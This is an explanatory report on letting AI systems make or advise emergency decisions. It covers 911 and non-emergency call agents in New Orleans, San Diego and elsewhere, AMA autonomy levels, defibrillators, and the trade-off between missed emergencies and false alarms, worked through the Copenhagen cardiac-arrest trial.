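# Letting AI Systems Make Emergency Decisions: Risks in Medicine, Dispatch, Insurance and Volunteer Networks

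## What changes when AI advice becomes a decision

Hospitals, emergency call centres, insurers and volunteer networks use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort and answer requests for urgent help. Many of these systems are advisory, which means they produce a score, a warning or a suggested next step that has no effect until a person acts on it. An autonomous system's output takes effect unless a person intervenes, and in some designs nobody can. The same software can work in either role. For example, a program that estimates the probability of a heart attack from a caller's answers is advisory if a dispatcher reads the estimate before deciding whether to send an ambulance, and autonomous if the estimate alone determines whether one is sent.

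When an AI system decides instead of advising, people lose the chance to catch its errors before it acts. A wrong estimate from an advisory system does harm only if someone accepts it, and a dispatcher who can hear the caller struggling for breath may well reject it. An autonomous system acts on the estimate without that check. How much protection is lost depends on how often people were catching the errors.

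### Emergency decisions and their errors

An emergency decision differs from an ordinary one in four respects. It often has to be made within minutes. Information is incomplete, because callers are frightened, patients may be unconscious and test results come later. The harm from a wrong choice is hard to undo. Heart muscle that dies during a long delay, for example, does not grow back. Demand also comes in surges, and a storm or a collapsed building can bring more calls in an hour than a centre's staff can answer. The short time and the surges favour an automated system that answers at once and handles many calls in parallel, while the incomplete information and irreversible harm favour a person who can notice what the standard questions leave out.

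Triage means sorting people by how urgently they need help. Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, as when a nurse mistakes a heart attack for indigestion and sends the patient back to the waiting room. Over-triage means rating a case as more urgent than it is, as when a dispatcher sends an ambulance to someone with indigestion. That patient may come to no harm, but the ambulance is unavailable if someone else has a heart attack.

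Many AI systems do a simpler version of the task and decide only whether a case is a real emergency. A miss is a failure to act on a real emergency, and a false alarm is acting when there is no emergency. The counts below are invented, for a system that screens 1,000 calls, 50 of them about real emergencies.

| | Real emergency | Not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System raises an alarm | 45 | 95 (false alarms) | 140 |
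| System raises no alarm | 5 (misses) | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the system flags, is 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity, the share of other cases that it correctly leaves unflagged, is 855 of 950, also 90%. The positive predictive value, the share of the system's alarms that are real emergencies, is only 45 of 140, or 32%, because harmless calls are much more common than serious ones. This value is lower where emergencies are rarer. If the same system moves to a telephone line where only 10 calls in 1,000 are real emergencies, it catches 9 of them and raises 99 false alarms, so its positive predictive value drops to about 8%.

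When the system only advises, a dispatcher can discard many of the 95 false alarms and may catch some of the 5 misses. Once the system is autonomous, crews go out on all 95 false alarms and no crew goes to the 5 people it missed.

### From advice to autonomy

The American Medical Association (AMA) has a scale for the steps in between. The association maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the set of codes with which American clinicians report their services, and the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which the CPT panel revised in May 2026, classifies medical software by its output and the part that output plays in care. Assistive software presents relevant data and leaves the interpretation to a physician. Augmentative software derives something new from the data, such as a risk score, but stops short of a conclusion. Autonomous software reaches a conclusion without a physician's involvement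 at the time, and the AMA divides it into three levels:

- Level I software recommends a diagnosis or a treatment. A physician or other qualified professional must use judgment to "either implement or reject" the recommendation.
- Level II software has an action ready to go. It must allow "a reasonable opportunity to negate the impending action prior to implementation", for instance by sounding an alert.
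- Level III software starts the treatment itself, and the treatment continues unless a physician or other qualified professional chooses to intervene. Physicians still review how the software performs, typically over many interventions.

Before this revision, the AMA's *Appendix S* (2025) was more explicit about who had to act first. A clinician had to act to implement a Level I conclusion, a Level II action came with an alert or an opportunity for override, and a clinician had to take the "initiative to contest" a Level III action.

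The AMA thus uses "autonomous" more broadly than most people do. Level I software is still advisory, because nothing happens until a clinician acts. The decision passes from the clinician to the software between Level I and Level II. If the clinician is busy with another patient and does nothing, a Level I recommendation lapses, while a Level II or Level III action goes ahead. Neither default is safe in itself, because the lapsed recommendation might have saved the patient.

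The scale is a limited guide to safety. The AMA wrote it to help applicants describe services for CPT codes, so a product's level reflects how it involves clinicians and doesn't measure how often it is right. The levels also describe how a product is designed to be used, which can differ from how people use it in practice. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study by legal scholars at Queen Mary University of London, describes a clear risk that people who formally make the final decision will stop exercising independent judgment and rubber-stamp the AI's suggestions. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) places "semi-autonomous" systems between decision support and full autonomy. Staff who are short of time or equipment may act on such a system's output without review, even if nobody ever decided to drop the review, so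 an organisation can hand over a decision without noticing.

Organisations can hand over more to agentic AI than to a tool such as a heart-attack detector, which answers one question. An agentic system plans and carries out several steps towards a goal without approval at each one. Reed and colleagues describe three things that such systems add to the language models behind chatbots: they choose and revise their own means of reaching the goal, they can use software tools and other AI systems, and they act directly on outside systems, for example by making a payment. Because the system works out how to reach the goal the user sets, its actions can surprise the people who started it.

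In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic describe an agent told to evaluate a patient for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The agent has to work out which tests to order, in what sequence, and how to interpret the results. Dinc and Ardic want explicit human approval for high-impact steps. They say current medical agents mostly gather information and prepare work, while clinicians keep the final decisions.

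When an agent works in linked steps, errors can carry forward. If it takes five steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, all five are right only about 77% of the time. A real chain can do better if a later step exposes an earlier mistake, but a small mistake can also become a large one if every later step relies on it. Dinc and Ardic note that agents often fail in how they carry out the workflow, by stopping too soon, using the wrong tool or not reporting that a case is ambiguous. Testing each step on its own would miss most of these failures. Approval at the end is also a weak remedy if the physician sees only the finished plan and not the misheard answer it was based on.

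### One patient, four decisions

Ruth, an invented patient, is 58 and lives a few miles outside a mid-sized American town. She wakes at two in the morning with pressure in her chest, and her husband calls 911.

Today a dispatcher at the call centre decides how urgent a call is and what to send. In *Governing AI in emergency communications*, Ramos, a Californian police chief, says the usual sequence has changed little since the 1980s: a person answers, types the information into a system, sets the priority and dispatches a unit. Rules already determine much of this decision. In Jonesboro, Arkansas, for example, dispatchers must ask a series of questions before they send an ambulance, and a protocol then matches the response to the seriousness of the case and the address, according to the City of Jonesboro. A caller outside the city gets first responders from the local fire department as well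 as the ambulance. The dispatcher still has to judge which answer the caller has really given.

Ruth's county also has a network of volunteers with defibrillators, devices that can restart a heart. The network has to decide whether to wake an off-duty nurse who lives two streets away, in case Ruth's heart stops before the ambulance arrives. Currently, the dispatcher's classification of the call triggers the alert, software picks the nearest volunteers, and each volunteer chooses whether to go. If the dispatcher has put the call in a low category, the nurse gets no alert.

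At the emergency department, a triage nurse decides how long Ruth can wait. A physician then decides on tests, treatment and "disposition", meaning whether a patient goes home, stays for observation or moves to a ward. AI is already used here in sepsis alerts, radiology worklists and software that drafts notes (Shuhan He, *The EM Physician's AI Stack*, 2026). The article, written for the American College of Emergency Physicians, proposes stricter rules the closer a tool comes to patient care, and one of its red lines is "Do not let an AI output decide disposition." This puts the limit between the AMA's Level I and Level II. Software may recommend that Ruth go home, but a physician must make the decision.

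After the treatment, the insurer decides in a claims review whether to pay for the emergency visit. If the hospital wants to schedule a further procedure, the insurer may also require prior authorization, which means it decides whether to pay before the procedure is done. Software checks Ruth's claim against the policy's rules, and a staff member reviews it if the software does not settle it. Nobody at the insurer has to decide in minutes, and a reviewer can see the final diagnosis, which Ruth's husband could not have known when he dialled.

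The four organisations are separate, but the same information passes through all of them. Suppose the call centre records Ruth's pain as indigestion. No volunteer gets an alert, the ambulance comes without urgency, the triage nurse reads a low-priority handover, and the insurer finds a call about indigestion in the file. Cottrell and Hsiung warn of this kind of chain in *Is your dispatch center ready for the next wave*: an undertrained call-taker working with AI triage or transcription may feed bad data into systems on which a whole agency relies. At present a person at each stage may reconsider Ruth's case, but handing the decision at any stage to AI removes that person.

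### Why organisations hand decisions over, and how far they have gone

The case for letting AI make emergency decisions starts with staff shortages at call centres. In a survey of 1,379 call-centre staff, 74% reported open positions and 58% reported difficulty hiring, according to Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*. American centres take more than 240 million calls a year and lose between 15% and over 30% of their dispatchers annually, according to figures in Police1's *How AI call automation can ease the strain on 911 centers*. The shortage delays callers, and Mother Jones' *America's 911 system is in the throes of its own emergency* (2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of them wait on hold each year. This weakens any comparison between AI and an attentive dispatcher, since some callers would otherwise be waiting for an answer.

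Anoka County, Minnesota, takes about 1,100 calls a day, and two-thirds of them are not emergencies, according to CBS News' *Anoka County to start using AI dispatcher for non-emergency calls*. The county's AI agent for those calls costs $60,000 a year, or about 22 cents a call if it answers them all. Surges in calls also make AI appealing. The county's director told CBS News that dispatchers were overwhelmed on a day with four simultaneous structure fires and then a grass fire. *Improving 911 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, from NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, describes a system for handling calls when a large building collapses. It finds the area producing the most calls and plays a recorded safety message to everyone calling from there, while callers from elsewhere reach a person. The system would decide on its own who gets to speak to a dispatcher, and it could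 divert a trapped caller whose injuries the recording does not cover.

*How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?*, published in March 2025 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, described AI in call centres as a decision-support tool that was arriving gradually. The State of AI in Public Safety survey of 740 emergency communications professionals, published in December 2026, found that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI (reported by Carey, 2026, in *Survey*). Respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and they broadly agreed that it will never replace human public safety workers. The 42% includes centres that are still comparing products and centres whose tools only support a dispatcher, so the share that have handed over a decision to AI is presumably much smaller.

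In Sumter County, Florida, software only supports the operators. It transcribes every 911 call and flags phrases such as "cardiac arrest", so that responders can set out while the operator is still asking questions (McDowell News, *Emergency assistance*). Few centres let AI answer the emergency line itself, and those that do set narrow limits. In New Orleans, AI takes a call only when all operators are busy and the caller is within 200 metres of a crash already on record (Tyler, 2026, *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies*).

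Medicine has gone further in some places. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that the panel has accepted 43 codes for AI services, compared with one in 2021, though that total includes assistive and augmentative software. Utah has piloted AI that renews some prescriptions. Brown and Yamoah report that, because radiologists are scarce in Tanzania, tuberculosis screening programmes there use X-ray software designed to work without a trained human reader, and a patient may receive a result that no clinician has checked.

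Of the routine tasks that the surveyed professionals favoured, only answering non-emergency calls involves a triage decision, because the system has to recognise callers who have an emergency and dialled the wrong line. Such systems are spreading quickly. FOX 13's *New AI system to field non-emergency calls in the Salt Lake Valley* reports that in November 2026, 24 of Utah's 28 emergency call centres already used one, and the Salt Lake Valley centre, which takes 600,000 non-emergency calls a year, was about to join them.

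An AI agent in Craighead County, Arkansas, cut dispatchers' non-emergency load by 56% over 30 days, according to Taylor's *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%*, which draws on local television reporting. Early on, it also told some people reporting car crashes to file a report online, when the county would have sent an officer. The agent now transfers callers straight to a dispatcher if they use words such as "emergency", "breathing" or "fire". If Ruth's husband had called that line, not wanting to make a fuss, and said only that her chest felt tight, he would have used none of those three words. Whether he reached a dispatcher would have depended on how the agent interpreted the rest of the call.

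## Choosing which decision to hand over

Some emergency tasks suit an autonomous system much better than others, however good the software is. Five questions help to tell them apart:

- How soon does harm come, compared with how soon a person could act? A machine that acts in seconds is worth most where a person would be too late. An insurer reviewing last month's claim gains little from that speed.
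- Can anyone undo the action? A dispatcher can recall an ambulance, but nobody can take back an electric shock to the heart.
- What happens when the system is unsure? It can do nothing, act anyway or pass the case to a person, which is called escalation. Its designers choose among these in advance.
- Are the inputs reliable? A sensor may work well in one place and badly in another, and a frightened caller may leave out the most important fact.
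- Does anyone later learn whether the decision was right? If not, the organisation cannot count its errors or correct them.

### Machines that have long acted alone

An automated external defibrillator, the portable kind that volunteers carry, decides whether to shock a person who has collapsed. Two pads on the chest pick up the heart's electrical signal, and software examines a few seconds of it at a time, measuring features such as the speed, height and regularity of the waves. Only two kinds of rhythm meet the criteria for a shock: ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and pumps no blood, and very fast ventricular tachycardia, a rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. A shock can stop either one and allow a normal rhythm to return. A shock does nothing for a heart with no electrical activity, so the device withholds it and its voice prompts call for chest compressions.

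Semi-automatic defibrillators charge themselves and then tell the rescuer to press a button. Fully automatic ones warn bystanders to stand clear, count down and deliver the shock themselves. Both analyse the heart rhythm in the same way. The button lets the rescuer make sure that nobody is touching the patient, but it does little to protect the patient from a wrong diagnosis, because few bystanders can read a heart rhythm.

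The American Heart Association's 1997 performance goals for automated external defibrillators call for a sensitivity above 90% for clear ventricular fibrillation and a specificity above 99% for normal rhythms. Rescuers make the device's task easier by attaching it only to someone who has collapsed and does not respond. A system that monitors people who are still on their feet lacks this screening. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Puticiu, Pop and colleagues, 2025) describes a Polish system that detects deadly rhythms, sounds an alarm for bystanders and sends the location to the ambulance service. Its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 97.8%, so 1,000 readings from healthy hearts would produce about 22 false alarms.

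Movement also distorts the signal. Puticiu and colleagues report that a neural network classified rhythms correctly more than 88% of the time during mechanical chest compressions, which could still leave about one reading in nine wrong. Current defibrillators generally prompt the rescuer to stop compressions while they analyse the rhythm, which makes the input more reliable but interrupts blood flow for a few seconds.

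An implanted defibrillator constantly monitors the heart of a patient at high risk. It shocks without anyone's approval, because the patient may be asleep or alone when the heart fails. It also shocks by mistake fairly often. Daubert and colleagues reported in 2008 that 83 of 719 patients with the device in the MADIT II trial (11.5%) received at least one inappropriate shock. Such shocks made up 184 of the 590 shock episodes (31%). Their most common trigger was atrial fibrillation, an irregular and often fast rhythm in the heart's upper chambers that seldom kills within minutes.

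A later trial suggests that implanted defibrillators had been acting too soon. In MADIT-RIT (Moss et al., 2012), 1,500 patients had devices programmed with standard settings, with a longer delay before treatment, or to treat only faster heartbeats. Either change cut the risk of a first inappropriate treatment by about three-quarters, and deaths did not rise. Many fast rhythms apparently stopped without treatment, so there was more time than the standard settings allowed. Researchers could establish this because the devices store the rhythm that preceded each shock, which lets a cardiologist judge afterwards whether the shock was right.

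Crash detection on phones, which Apple introduced with the iPhone 14 in 2022, is a newer case. If the phone's sensors register what looks like a severe car crash, it sounds an alarm and calls the emergency number unless the owner cancels within about 20 seconds. This default suits an unconscious driver but not a skier who falls, gets up and never notices the phone inside a thick jacket. The Colorado Sun reported that the dispatch centre in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automated crash calls from the county's ski areas over one weekend in December 2022, and that none concerned a real emergency.

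Dispatchers in Summit County learned of these false alarms quickly because each one reached a person who could call back. If a phone fails to call after a real crash, dispatchers hear nothing from it. AI that answers phone calls has the same problem, since a needless transfer annoys a dispatcher immediately, but a missed emergency may never be discovered.

### One question on New Orleans' 911 line

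The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), which runs 911 in New Orleans, has let AI answer some crash calls since the autumn of 2023. The procedure, as set out in OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), has five steps:

1. Someone reports a car crash, and the centre logs it and notifies responders.
2. Another 911 call comes in from within 200 metres of that crash while all operators are busy.
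3. The AI answers as New Orleans 911 and asks one question: is the call about the crash at that location?
4. If the caller responds with anything but "yes", in any language, the call goes back to the queue for a human operator.
5. If the caller says yes, the AI explains that 911 knows about the accident. It asks callers who were involved or have more information to stay on the line, and tells the others that they may hang up.

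The task is unusually well suited to autonomy. Responders already know about the crash, so a passer-by who hangs up loses nothing, and a caller with a more urgent problem may get through sooner. Alex Dizengof, a cofounder of Carbyne, which makes the tool, says that before it was introduced, a person calling about a heart attack had to wait behind everyone reporting the same collision. The district told Fox News that the AI cannot end a call, send responders or rank a call's urgency, and that it is not a large language model like the one behind ChatGPT. Calls it can't interpret go to a person.

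The savings are substantial, though all the figures come from the district or the vendor. The AI handles 15 to 18 of every 20 calls about a single accident, according to IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls*. Carbyne reports that distressed callers got an answer up to 40 seconds sooner on average.

The procedure is weakest after a caller says "yes". Normally the centre rings back people who hang up before an operator answers. If a caller confirms the crash and then hangs up, the call does not count as abandoned, so nobody has to ring back, the district's director, Karl Fasold, explained in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*. That is sensible for a passer-by, but if a caller has seen a second collision 150 metres from the first and says yes by mistake, the centre may not learn of the second collision from that call. It does keep the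 recording and the caller's details, so an investigator could trace the person later.

The location rule can also pick up calls about something much worse than a crash. On 1 January 2025 a man drove a truck into the crowd on Bourbon Street and killed 14 people. An AI agent answered the first two 911 calls before routing them to a human, and for roughly 20 seconds the incident was treated as a hit-and-run, Fasold said in Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*. It is unclear why the AI answered the first calls if the rule requires a crash to be on record already. Both calls reached a person, so the default worked. But the district's spokesman, Jay Vise, told IBTimes UK that for violent crimes a human will always be "the first voice you hear". The district cannot guarantee that while the tool is running, because the software has to answer before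 anyone knows what the caller will report.

Vise also said that the district audited every call the AI handled in the trial phase and that "100 percent were processed properly". The district did not say what it meant by that. It was slightly more specific with Fox News, saying that staff reviewed all calls from the first three months and found no false positives or false negatives. Fox News takes this to mean that the AI handled the calls it was meant to handle and no others. If so, the audit tested whether the software followed its rules. Reviewers would not learn whether a caller who said yes and hung up had needed help, unless the recording happened to show it. A clean record is also weak evidence about very rare errors until the number of calls is large.

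Academics at Tulane University in New Orleans disagree about how much this matters. Rob Lalka, of its business school, objects that "if you get it wrong just once, someone's life is on the line". Nick Mattei, a computer scientist, thinks AI can be a powerful way to free up public resources in "very well-contained applications". Mattei and a colleague, Aron Culotta, know of no city or national policy that specifically governs such systems. They also point out that the district doesn't explicitly tell callers they are speaking to AI. Culotta says the public is responsible for demanding transparency.

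Lalka's standard is too strict as a test of whether to use the tool, because someone could die under the old queue too, but it is a fair reason to ask for the audit's definitions. The main argument for New Orleans's use of the AI is that it decides so little, which would change if the district widened its use. In *OPCD responds to article on use of AI* (Fasold), the district promises not to add other kinds of 911 call "until and unless we can ensure its functionality".

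### Non-emergency lines in Lake County and San Diego

Fasold is much less worried about 311, the city's line for information and non-urgent requests. He says in Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026) that if AI makes a mistake there, "it's not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience". Many other centres have followed the same reasoning and given AI a far broader task than New Orleans has.

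Because of a severe staff shortage, Lake County, Indiana, uses an AI call-taker named AVA for non-emergency calls. AVA handled more than 35,000 of these calls in six months, and a staff member checks its work, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026).

The San Diego County Sheriff's Office has published much more about how it prepared. Its non-emergency line receives 1,200 to 1,800 calls a day, and the same operators answer that line and 911. Police1's *How San Diego County uses AI to answer non-emergency calls* describes how staff spent six months testing an AI product called Hyper and training it on tens of thousands of recordings. They tried to confuse it and sent its errors to the company to fix. Hyper then took live calls for five minutes at a time, later for ten minutes and eventually for a few hours, with staff ready to intervene.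 The office left it on around the clock only after it had performed well during the 12 busiest hours of the day.

Hyper asks what the caller needs and may ask follow-up questions. It can then answer, text a link or transfer the call, either to another agency or, if it judges that the call involves an emergency, to the emergency line. *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI* (Figueroa, 2026) reports that Hyper diverted almost 20% of non-emergency calls from 911 dispatchers in its first week. On one Tuesday that month, callers who still needed a dispatcher waited an average of 128 seconds, compared with 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier. One day is weak evidence, though the office later told Police1 that waits had halved.

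If Hyper cannot determine how to handle a call, it puts the caller in the queue for a dispatcher. This is safer than guessing, but a caller with an unrecognised emergency could wait two minutes in a queue they would have skipped by dialling 911. The safeguard also depends on Hyper detecting its own uncertainty, so it won't catch an emergency that Hyper confidently mistakes for a routine request.

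San Diego's system and the one in Craighead County, Arkansas, also recognise emergencies differently. The Arkansas system listens for trigger words, according to KASU's *Jonesboro Police Introduce AI Call Taker For Non-Emergency Calls* (2026), while Hyper considers the caller's entire statement. A list of words is easy to inspect, so its gaps are easy to find. Software that interprets whole sentences may well recognise an emergency when a caller mentions only a tight chest, but it is harder to predict which emergencies it will miss.

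Police in Peel, a region near Toronto, adopted Hyper in July 2026 but have given no details of how Hyper decides what counts as an emergency, according to The Pointer's *AI is now screening non-emergency calls to Peel Police* (2026). Patrick Watson, who researches policing at the University of Toronto, worries that the language model relies on conventional usage, while many of Peel's callers use vernacular terms. He sees the real danger as "the false negative, where that call goes off into the ether". San Diego trained Hyper on local place names and dialect, which addresses part of this problem. Neither agency has published error rates for callers with different accents or first languages.

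### Deciding that a call can wait

Agencies often reassure the public that these systems do not handle emergencies. CRESA, the dispatch agency for Clark County, Washington, states in *Meet AVA* that AVA "only answers 311 non-emergency calls" and automatically transfers any caller who describes an emergency to a live call-taker. San Diego's communications commander also stresses that Hyper does not answer 911 calls.

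These statements describe the telephone number, but callers often dial the wrong one, so the number dialled doesn't settle what they need. In July 2023, nearly half of the 911 calls to Peel's dispatch centre were not emergencies, The Pointer reports. People also make the opposite mistake. During the first 48 hours of a severe storm in Snohomish County, Washington, the non-emergency line took roughly 2,500 calls, and AVA flagged 149 of them, about 6%, as potential emergencies, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. One came from a woman whose husband had an underlying health condition and was trapped in a chair lift between floors. AVA sent her call straight to an emergency dispatcher.

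To find those 149 calls, the software also had to decide that the other 2,350 or so could wait. This is triage, and the county's 911 agency lists the function as "Rapid Call Triage" (SNO911, 2024). KIRO 7's *A bot named Ava is answering your non-emergency calls in Kitsap County* (2026) includes a demonstration of such a decision. When a caller reports a car break-in, Ava offers to text a link to an online form. When another caller reports following a suspected drunk driver, Ava marks the call as a potential emergency and transfers it to a dispatcher. Sending the second caller a form instead would have been under-triage, just as it would have been if a dispatcher had done it.

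Some systems also start the response. The Arkansas system can enter a non-emergency call into the dispatch system so that an officer can go out, according to Jonesboro Right Now. Kane's *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* describes the non-emergency line in Arlington County, Virginia, where callers first hear an instruction to hang up and dial 911 in an emergency. The software then matches the reason the caller gives to a topic such as storm damage, asks the caller to confirm it and texts a link to the right web page. Callers can opt out and wait for a person. Otherwise the service thanks them and disconnects the call, which the New Orleans tool cannot do.

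A single accuracy figure would be a poor measure of such a system. At one centre, about 600 people called the non-emergency line within two hours to report a power cut, and one of them depended on a lifesaving medical device that had stopped working. The AI recognised the danger and connected that caller to a 911 operator, according to the chief executive of its maker, Aurelian, in the Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance*. A system that treated all 600 calls as routine would have been right 99.8% of the time but might have let that caller die.

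### Missing records of misrouted calls

The clearest documented case of misrouting is the one in Craighead County, where the AI sent crash callers to an online form. Taylor does not report how many callers this affected or whether anyone was hurt. Dispatchers reported the errors to administrators, who fix such problems themselves or send them to the programmer. News reports and the agencies' accounts describe no misrouted emergencies in Lake County or San Diego, and only one in New Orleans, where the Bourbon Street attack was briefly mislabelled.

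This silence is weak evidence of safety, because the agencies mostly measure call volume and time. Arlington's paper records 74,601 interactions with its automated service between May 2024 and February 2025 but gives no error rate. San Diego has reported shorter waits and the share of calls diverted. If Hyper diverts 20% of 1,200 to 1,800 daily calls, 240 to 360 callers a day never reach a 911 dispatcher. If Hyper missed an emergency in even one in 1,000 of those calls, the county would have a missed emergency every three or four days. Nobody has published a figure that would confirm or rule out that rate.

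Human dispatchers also miss emergencies, failing to recognise up to a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital during the first call, according to Puticiu and colleagues. An agency therefore needs to compare its dispatchers' error rate with the AI's on the same kinds of call. It could estimate the AI's error rate by ringing back a random sample of the callers who never reached a dispatcher and asking what happened to them. Lake County has someone check AVA's work, which helps, but a checker who has only the recording cannot know what the caller left out.

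## Weighing missed emergencies against false alarms

An agency may find that its software misses fewer emergencies than its dispatchers but raises more false alarms. To judge which did better, it must decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss. Every system that acts on an estimate contains such a decision, even if the agency only kept the vendor's default setting. According to M3 India (2021), software that Swedish researchers tried on emergency calls could run at several false-positive rates, so it could be set to flag cardiac arrests more or less readily.

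### When to act on an uncertain estimate

Suppose a system estimates that a call concerns a real emergency with probability p. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, each compared with the result of the right decision. If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it does nothing, the expected cost is pM. Acting is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

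p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability of an emergency above which the system should act. It is 1/5, or 20%, if a miss is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, and 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so nobody has to put a dollar value on either error.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how someone weighs the two errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, even if he has never thought of it that way. Likewise, anyone who knows a dispatch system's threshold can work out how much worse its owner considers a missed emergency than a false alarm.

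Physicians have long used this reasoning. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who wrote the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the harm of treating one who doesn't. Failing to treat a sick patient forfeits B, so B is M and H is F, and the two formulas are the same. The threshold is low for malaria because the disease can kill quickly, and close to 100% for chemotherapy because the treatment is so toxic.

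M is easy to overstate. Most people whose hearts stop outside a hospital die even if the dispatcher recognises the arrest at once, so M should include only the harm that acting would have prevented. In Sweden, 10.8% of patients were alive after 30 days when the ambulance was sent within 70 seconds, compared with 9.3% when it took more than 100 seconds, according to Byrsell (2024), in *Race against time*. Part of that 1.5-point gap may come from differences between the calls, since dispatchers act fastest when the caller describes the collapse clearly. Another reason for caution is a randomised trial, reported in UA.News' *Training did not improve cardiac arrest survival*, in which training dispatchers, ambulance crews and potential bystanders did not improve survival, although the benefit may need more time to appear.

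Some designers prefer false alarms to missed emergencies without stating an acceptable ratio between them. INFORMS's *Digital First Responder* (2026) describes a language model that rated the urgency of 100 cases from an emergency medicine handbook. It matched the handbook's rating in 56 cases, rated 2 too low and rated the other 42 too high. The designers accept extra precautionary checks to miss fewer dangerous cases. That may be right in a quiet emergency department, but in a full one, the 42 patients rated too high would make sicker people wait.

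### Rare emergencies

In *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, a study of English ambulance calls, 184 of 39,136 dispatches were for cardiac arrests. The call handlers recognised 134 of the arrests and wrongly identified an arrest in 74 other cases, so 64% of their alarms were right. Software with a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 97.4% would have recognised about 156 of the arrests. It would also have raised about 1,010 false alarms, so only 13% of its alarms would have been right.

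An alarm from such software still multiplies the odds of an arrest by about 33, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate (0.85/0.026). But the odds start at 1 to 212, so they rise only to about 33 to 212.

A 13% chance of cardiac arrest can still justify automatic action. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1/51, or about 2%, well below 13%. A low positive predictive value counts against automatic action only if it falls below that threshold.

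### The Copenhagen trial

The Danish company Corti made the software with those error rates. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested it on live calls to Copenhagen's emergency medical service from September 2018 to December 2019. Every second, the software estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far and flagged the call if the estimate passed a set threshold.

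The computer then randomly either displayed the alert prominently on the dispatcher's main screen or recorded it but kept it hidden. Dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore an alert. If they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. The researchers later used the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry to find out which patients had actually had an arrest.

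The service received 226,130 calls, but the software processed only 169,049 because the servers were too small for the load. It flagged 5,847 calls, and the researchers randomised 5,242 of them. Most of these alerts were false. The researchers excluded the false alerts and other cases, such as those where someone had begun cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) before calling, which left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests to compare.

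Dispatchers who saw the alerts recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%), compared with 304 of 336 (90.5%) for those who did not. If the alerts had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time (P = .15). The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gap of 10 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a real improvement of 2 or 3. The alerts didn't speed up recognition, which took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups. Because dispatchers ignored correct alerts, the better software made little or no difference to patients.

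Across all 169,049 calls, which included 1,110 cardiac arrests, the software found 85.0% of the arrests and the dispatchers found 77.5%. The software's specificity was lower, at 97.4% against 99.6%, and only 17.8% of its alarms were right, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers'. The dispatchers' 77.5% is lower than their rate in either trial group because the trial compared only arrests that the software had flagged, which were presumably the clearer ones.

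Speech recognition and language models have improved greatly since 2018, so these error rates are a poor guide to the performance of a system that a centre might buy now. The trial still matters because there are few others. Puticiu and colleagues found only three studies on recognising arrests and activating the emergency response. The trial also provides the counts that a centre would need to estimate the cost of automatic dispatch.

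### If every alert had sent an ambulance

Dispatchers failed to recognise 22 arrests in the group that saw alerts and 32 in the group that did not. The software had flagged all 54, so automatic dispatch would have sent a full response to each.

It would also have sent a full response to all 4,283 false alerts. In 2,764 of those cases the dispatcher had already sent one, perhaps because the patient was unconscious for some other reason. The other 1,519 would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968, or about 3 more a day on top of roughly 116.

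Dividing the 1,519 extra false alarms by the 54 extra arrests recognised gives about 28 false alarms per arrest. Automatic dispatch is therefore worthwhile if a miss is more than about 28 times as bad as a false alarm. The chance of an arrest in these disputed cases was about 54 in 1,573, or 3.4%, so this is the same as saying that the action threshold must be below 3.4%.

The relevant probability is the chance of an arrest when the software raises an alarm and the dispatcher disagrees. Using the software's positive predictive value instead gives a very different answer. If 17.8% of alerts are right, a miss needs to be only 4.6 times as bad as a false alarm to justify automation. But dispatchers had already recognised most of the arrests that the software correctly flagged, and automation adds nothing when the ambulance is already on its way.

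The figure of 28 is approximate. The 54 missed arrests come only from the 654 that the researchers analysed, while the false alerts come from all the randomised calls, so the true ratio may be somewhat lower. But the count includes only ambulances, not the physician-staffed vehicles that a full response also requires. Blomberg and colleagues do not report what the 54 patients received instead. If an ambulance was already on its way to many of them, automatic dispatch would have helped them less.

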